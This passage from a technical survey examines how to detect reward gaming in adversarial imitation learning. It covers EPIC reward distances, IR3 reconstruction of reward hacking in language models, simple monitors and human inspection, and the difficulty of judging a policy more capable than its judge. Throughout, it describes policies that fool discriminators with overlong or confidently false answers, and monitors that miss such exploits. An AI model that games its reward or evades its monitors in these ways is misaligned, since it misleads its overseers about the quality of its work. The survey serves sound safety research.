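State divergence has limits as a test for gaming. It ignores the policy's actions and the order of the states. It also needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which is easier to define for joint angles than for images or text. Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose among finished and partly trained policies, but a policy trained to minimise it might learn to exploit it too.

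### Held-out demonstrations, simple monitors and inspection

Testing the discriminator on demonstrations it never trained on can show whether it has memorised its training demonstrations. In the block-lifting experiments, this test revealed discriminators that rejected new demonstrations from the same expert. But it can't show whether the discriminator overrates behaviour that the expert never produces, because the demonstrations contain no such behaviour.

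In Hussenot and colleagues' study, measures computed on held-out demonstrations worked about as well for choosing policies as those computed on the training demonstrations. The held-out sets had only five trajectories each, so their estimates were noisier.

Simple monitors work well for exploits that designers expect. For example, response length exposed the student that gamed GAD's frozen discriminator. A student that gamed the discriminator with confident but false claims could have kept its answers at a normal length and escaped this check.

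People who inspect a policy's outputs can notice failures that nobody thought to measure, such as a music model that keeps returning to the same two chords. But they can check only a small share of the outputs, so they may never see a rare exploit. They may also fail to recognise an exploit they do see, since an answer that fools a discriminator may fool a person for the same reason.

### Comparing reward functions

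Another approach is to examine the learned reward instead of the policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a distance called EPIC, which compares two reward functions without training a policy on either.

EPIC first removes shaping, the kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and let m₀ be the average of m(s) over random states. EPIC changes the reward for each transition to

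R(s, a, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · m₀

It then computes the correlation c between the two adjusted rewards on a set of test transitions. The distance is

√((1 − c)/2)

It is 0 for rewards that agree up to shaping and scale, 0.707 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a simulated point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared several learned rewards with the true one, then trained new policies on each. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

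| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return of the policy trained alongside it | True return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.57 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | – | −30.4 |

The policies trained alongside AIRL's rewards did about as well as the policy trained on the true reward, even though the learned rewards were poor. So a good policy doesn't validate the reward it trained on, and a large EPIC distance doesn't show that the existing policy has gamed its reward. The distance is a better guide to what might happen if designers reused the reward.

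Mirage is an artificial reward that equals the true one except near one out-of-the-way place, where it is higher than at the goal. The table's distances use test data from a mixture of expert and random actions. With data from the expert alone, Mirage's distance falls to 0.00005, because the expert never goes near that place. A discriminator that overrates behaviour outside its training data poses the same problem. Gleave and colleagues point out that no test that treats the reward as a black box can predict what happens on transitions missing from the test data.

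Their theorem makes the same condition explicit. The true reward lost by training on the wrong reward function is at most

16K · ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) · (EPIC distance)

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K limits how much more often the two optimal policies may visit a transition than the test data do. If either policy visits a transition that never appears in the test data, no finite K is large enough, so the bound gives no guarantee.

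EPIC fits AIRL better than GAIL, because EPIC measures correlation and GAIL's ideal final reward has no variation to correlate, being the same for every pair. A real discriminator's final output does vary, but some of that variation may be noise. EPIC also needs the true reward, which is available only on benchmarks. Where it isn't available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a result that several methods share is more likely to be right. Several discriminators can still share an error, for example if the demonstrations all have the same tint.

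Later work has looked for better distances between reward functions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating rewards on transitions between all pairs of states. Many of those transitions are impossible, and a discriminator's output for them is arbitrary. *STARC* proposes a family of distances that give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Both methods still need a reference reward to compare the learned reward with.

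### Reconstructing what the policy learned to pursue

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, infer a reward from the changes in a language model's answers. They designed the method for models trained on human preferences. It needs answers from the model before and after that training, but not the reward model itself:

1. A network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. Its score estimates how much more likely the answer has become, up to a constant for each prompt.
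2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a signal into separate features, splits this score into contributions that people can interpret, such as repetition or unnecessary caveats.
3. The researchers compare these contributions on known examples of reward hacking with their usual values. They flag features that raise the score and are unusually strong in the hacked examples.

The flagged features can then identify other hacked answers. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random hacked answer above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rules of thumb were specific to each problem, such as using length to detect overlong answers.

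| Type of hacking | Original reward | Rule of thumb | IR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test of over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Beigi and colleagues didn't test IR3 on adversarial imitation. It could probably compare a student's answers before and after adversarial training, because it needs only samples. But the learned reward changes throughout training, so the reconstructed reward would describe the overall change in behaviour rather than any reward the student received. Much of that change might also be real progress towards the expert's behaviour.

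IR3 also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like, which makes IR3 less useful for finding new kinds of exploit. IR3 works only after training, so it can't stop a policy from learning an exploit.

### When the policy is more capable than its judge

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares an AI system that does what its user would rate highly with one that does what the user would do. He argues that the first approach suits weak reasoners, which probably can't "fool" the user, while the second suits very powerful reasoners, which can imitate a person successfully. He expects practical systems to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others, and would like a procedure with the advantages of both approaches.

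Adversarial imitation doesn't automatically provide one. Although its aim is imitation, its reward comes from a discriminator, so a policy too weak to reproduce the expert's work may still be capable enough to produce something the discriminator mistakes for it.

Example:

Suppose a publisher who can't read Japanese judges translations by how natural the English sounds. If a translator doesn't understand a passage and invents a smooth replacement, the publisher will accept it, although anyone who knew both languages would notice the mistake.

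Retraining a discriminator won't correct an exploit if the discriminator lacks the ability or the information to recognise it. The theoretical limits on small discriminators are consistent with this.

Christiano's broader proposal is to make the judge more capable along with the system it judges. In capability amplification, a person works with several copies of the current AI system, and this team oversees the training of a somewhat more capable successor. Copies of the successor then join the team, and the process repeats. Judging every action may be too much work for the team, so the successor would also have to learn from occasional judgements.

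*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues that the parts of the scheme don't seem to all work together in any concrete version. For example, if each generation inherits an undetected flaw, a larger team of copies may also miss it.

The usual reply to the worry about weak judges is that judging can be easier than producing. Checking whether a given combination of four numbers makes 24 takes a little arithmetic, but finding one that does may take a long search. A discriminator can also have information that the policy lacks. The publisher could spot an invented sentence much more easily with a trusted translation of the same passage.

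This advantage doesn't exist for every task. For example, checking a subtle mathematical argument can be as hard as constructing it. Also, a discriminator can identify the policy from one reliable difference, but a useful reward has to depend on the differences that matter for the task.

### Evidence on relative strength

RARO allows a rough comparison between tasks that are easy to judge and tasks that are hard to judge. Cai and colleagues write that they expect the critic to need to be at least as capable as the policy, and they let it reason before giving its verdict. Checking an answer is easy in their version of Countdown, a puzzle with four numbers, but in DeepMath it often means solving the problem again. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and, for comparison, includes policies trained with a program that checks their answers.

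| Task and policy size | Before training | RARO | Trained with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that the checker made possible in Countdown, and between 55% and 60% in DeepMath. If we measure improvement from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that copied the expert's answers, the shares are 81% and 37%. These results support the reply for tasks where judging is easy and the worry for tasks where it isn't. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and a lower score doesn't show that the policy gamed the critic.

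Weakening the critic within one task also hurt the policy. Without the critic's reasoning, the smallest DeepMath policy solved 35.9% of problems, about the same as copying the expert's answers, instead of 41.3%. Since the critic and the policy share a network, the policy may also have lost some benefit from the critic's training in reasoning.

By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that RARO's critic could improve on the policy's answers. When the critic chose between 16 of the policy's answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 53.6% for the smallest policy and 57.9% for the 3-billion-parameter one. So even a critic that shares the policy's network can sometimes pick better answers than the policy produces on its first attempt.

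Poems can't be checked against a correct answer, so Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 as an outside judge. It chose the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem over the expert's in only 25% of comparisons. A more capable judge can therefore find a large gap between the policy and the expert after adversarial training, although GPT-5's choices may not match those of human readers.

Gao and colleagues' experiments with preference models provide the closest evidence on what happens when only the policy becomes more capable. The larger of the two policies wasn't noticeably more prone to over-optimisation. However, the range of policy sizes was narrow, and the preference models, unlike a discriminator, didn't keep learning.

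In adversarial imitation, the available comparisons don't separate the policy's ability from the discriminator's. RARO's critic grows with its policy because they share a network, and GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student. These experiments also rely on known answers or on outside judges such as GPT-5, which are far more capable than the policies they score. Such judging wouldn't be possible for a policy that surpassed every available judge. A more direct test would train policies of several sizes against a discriminator of fixed size, on a task with known answers that the discriminator doesn't receive. It would then measure whether the learned reward stops tracking true accuracy sooner for larger policies.
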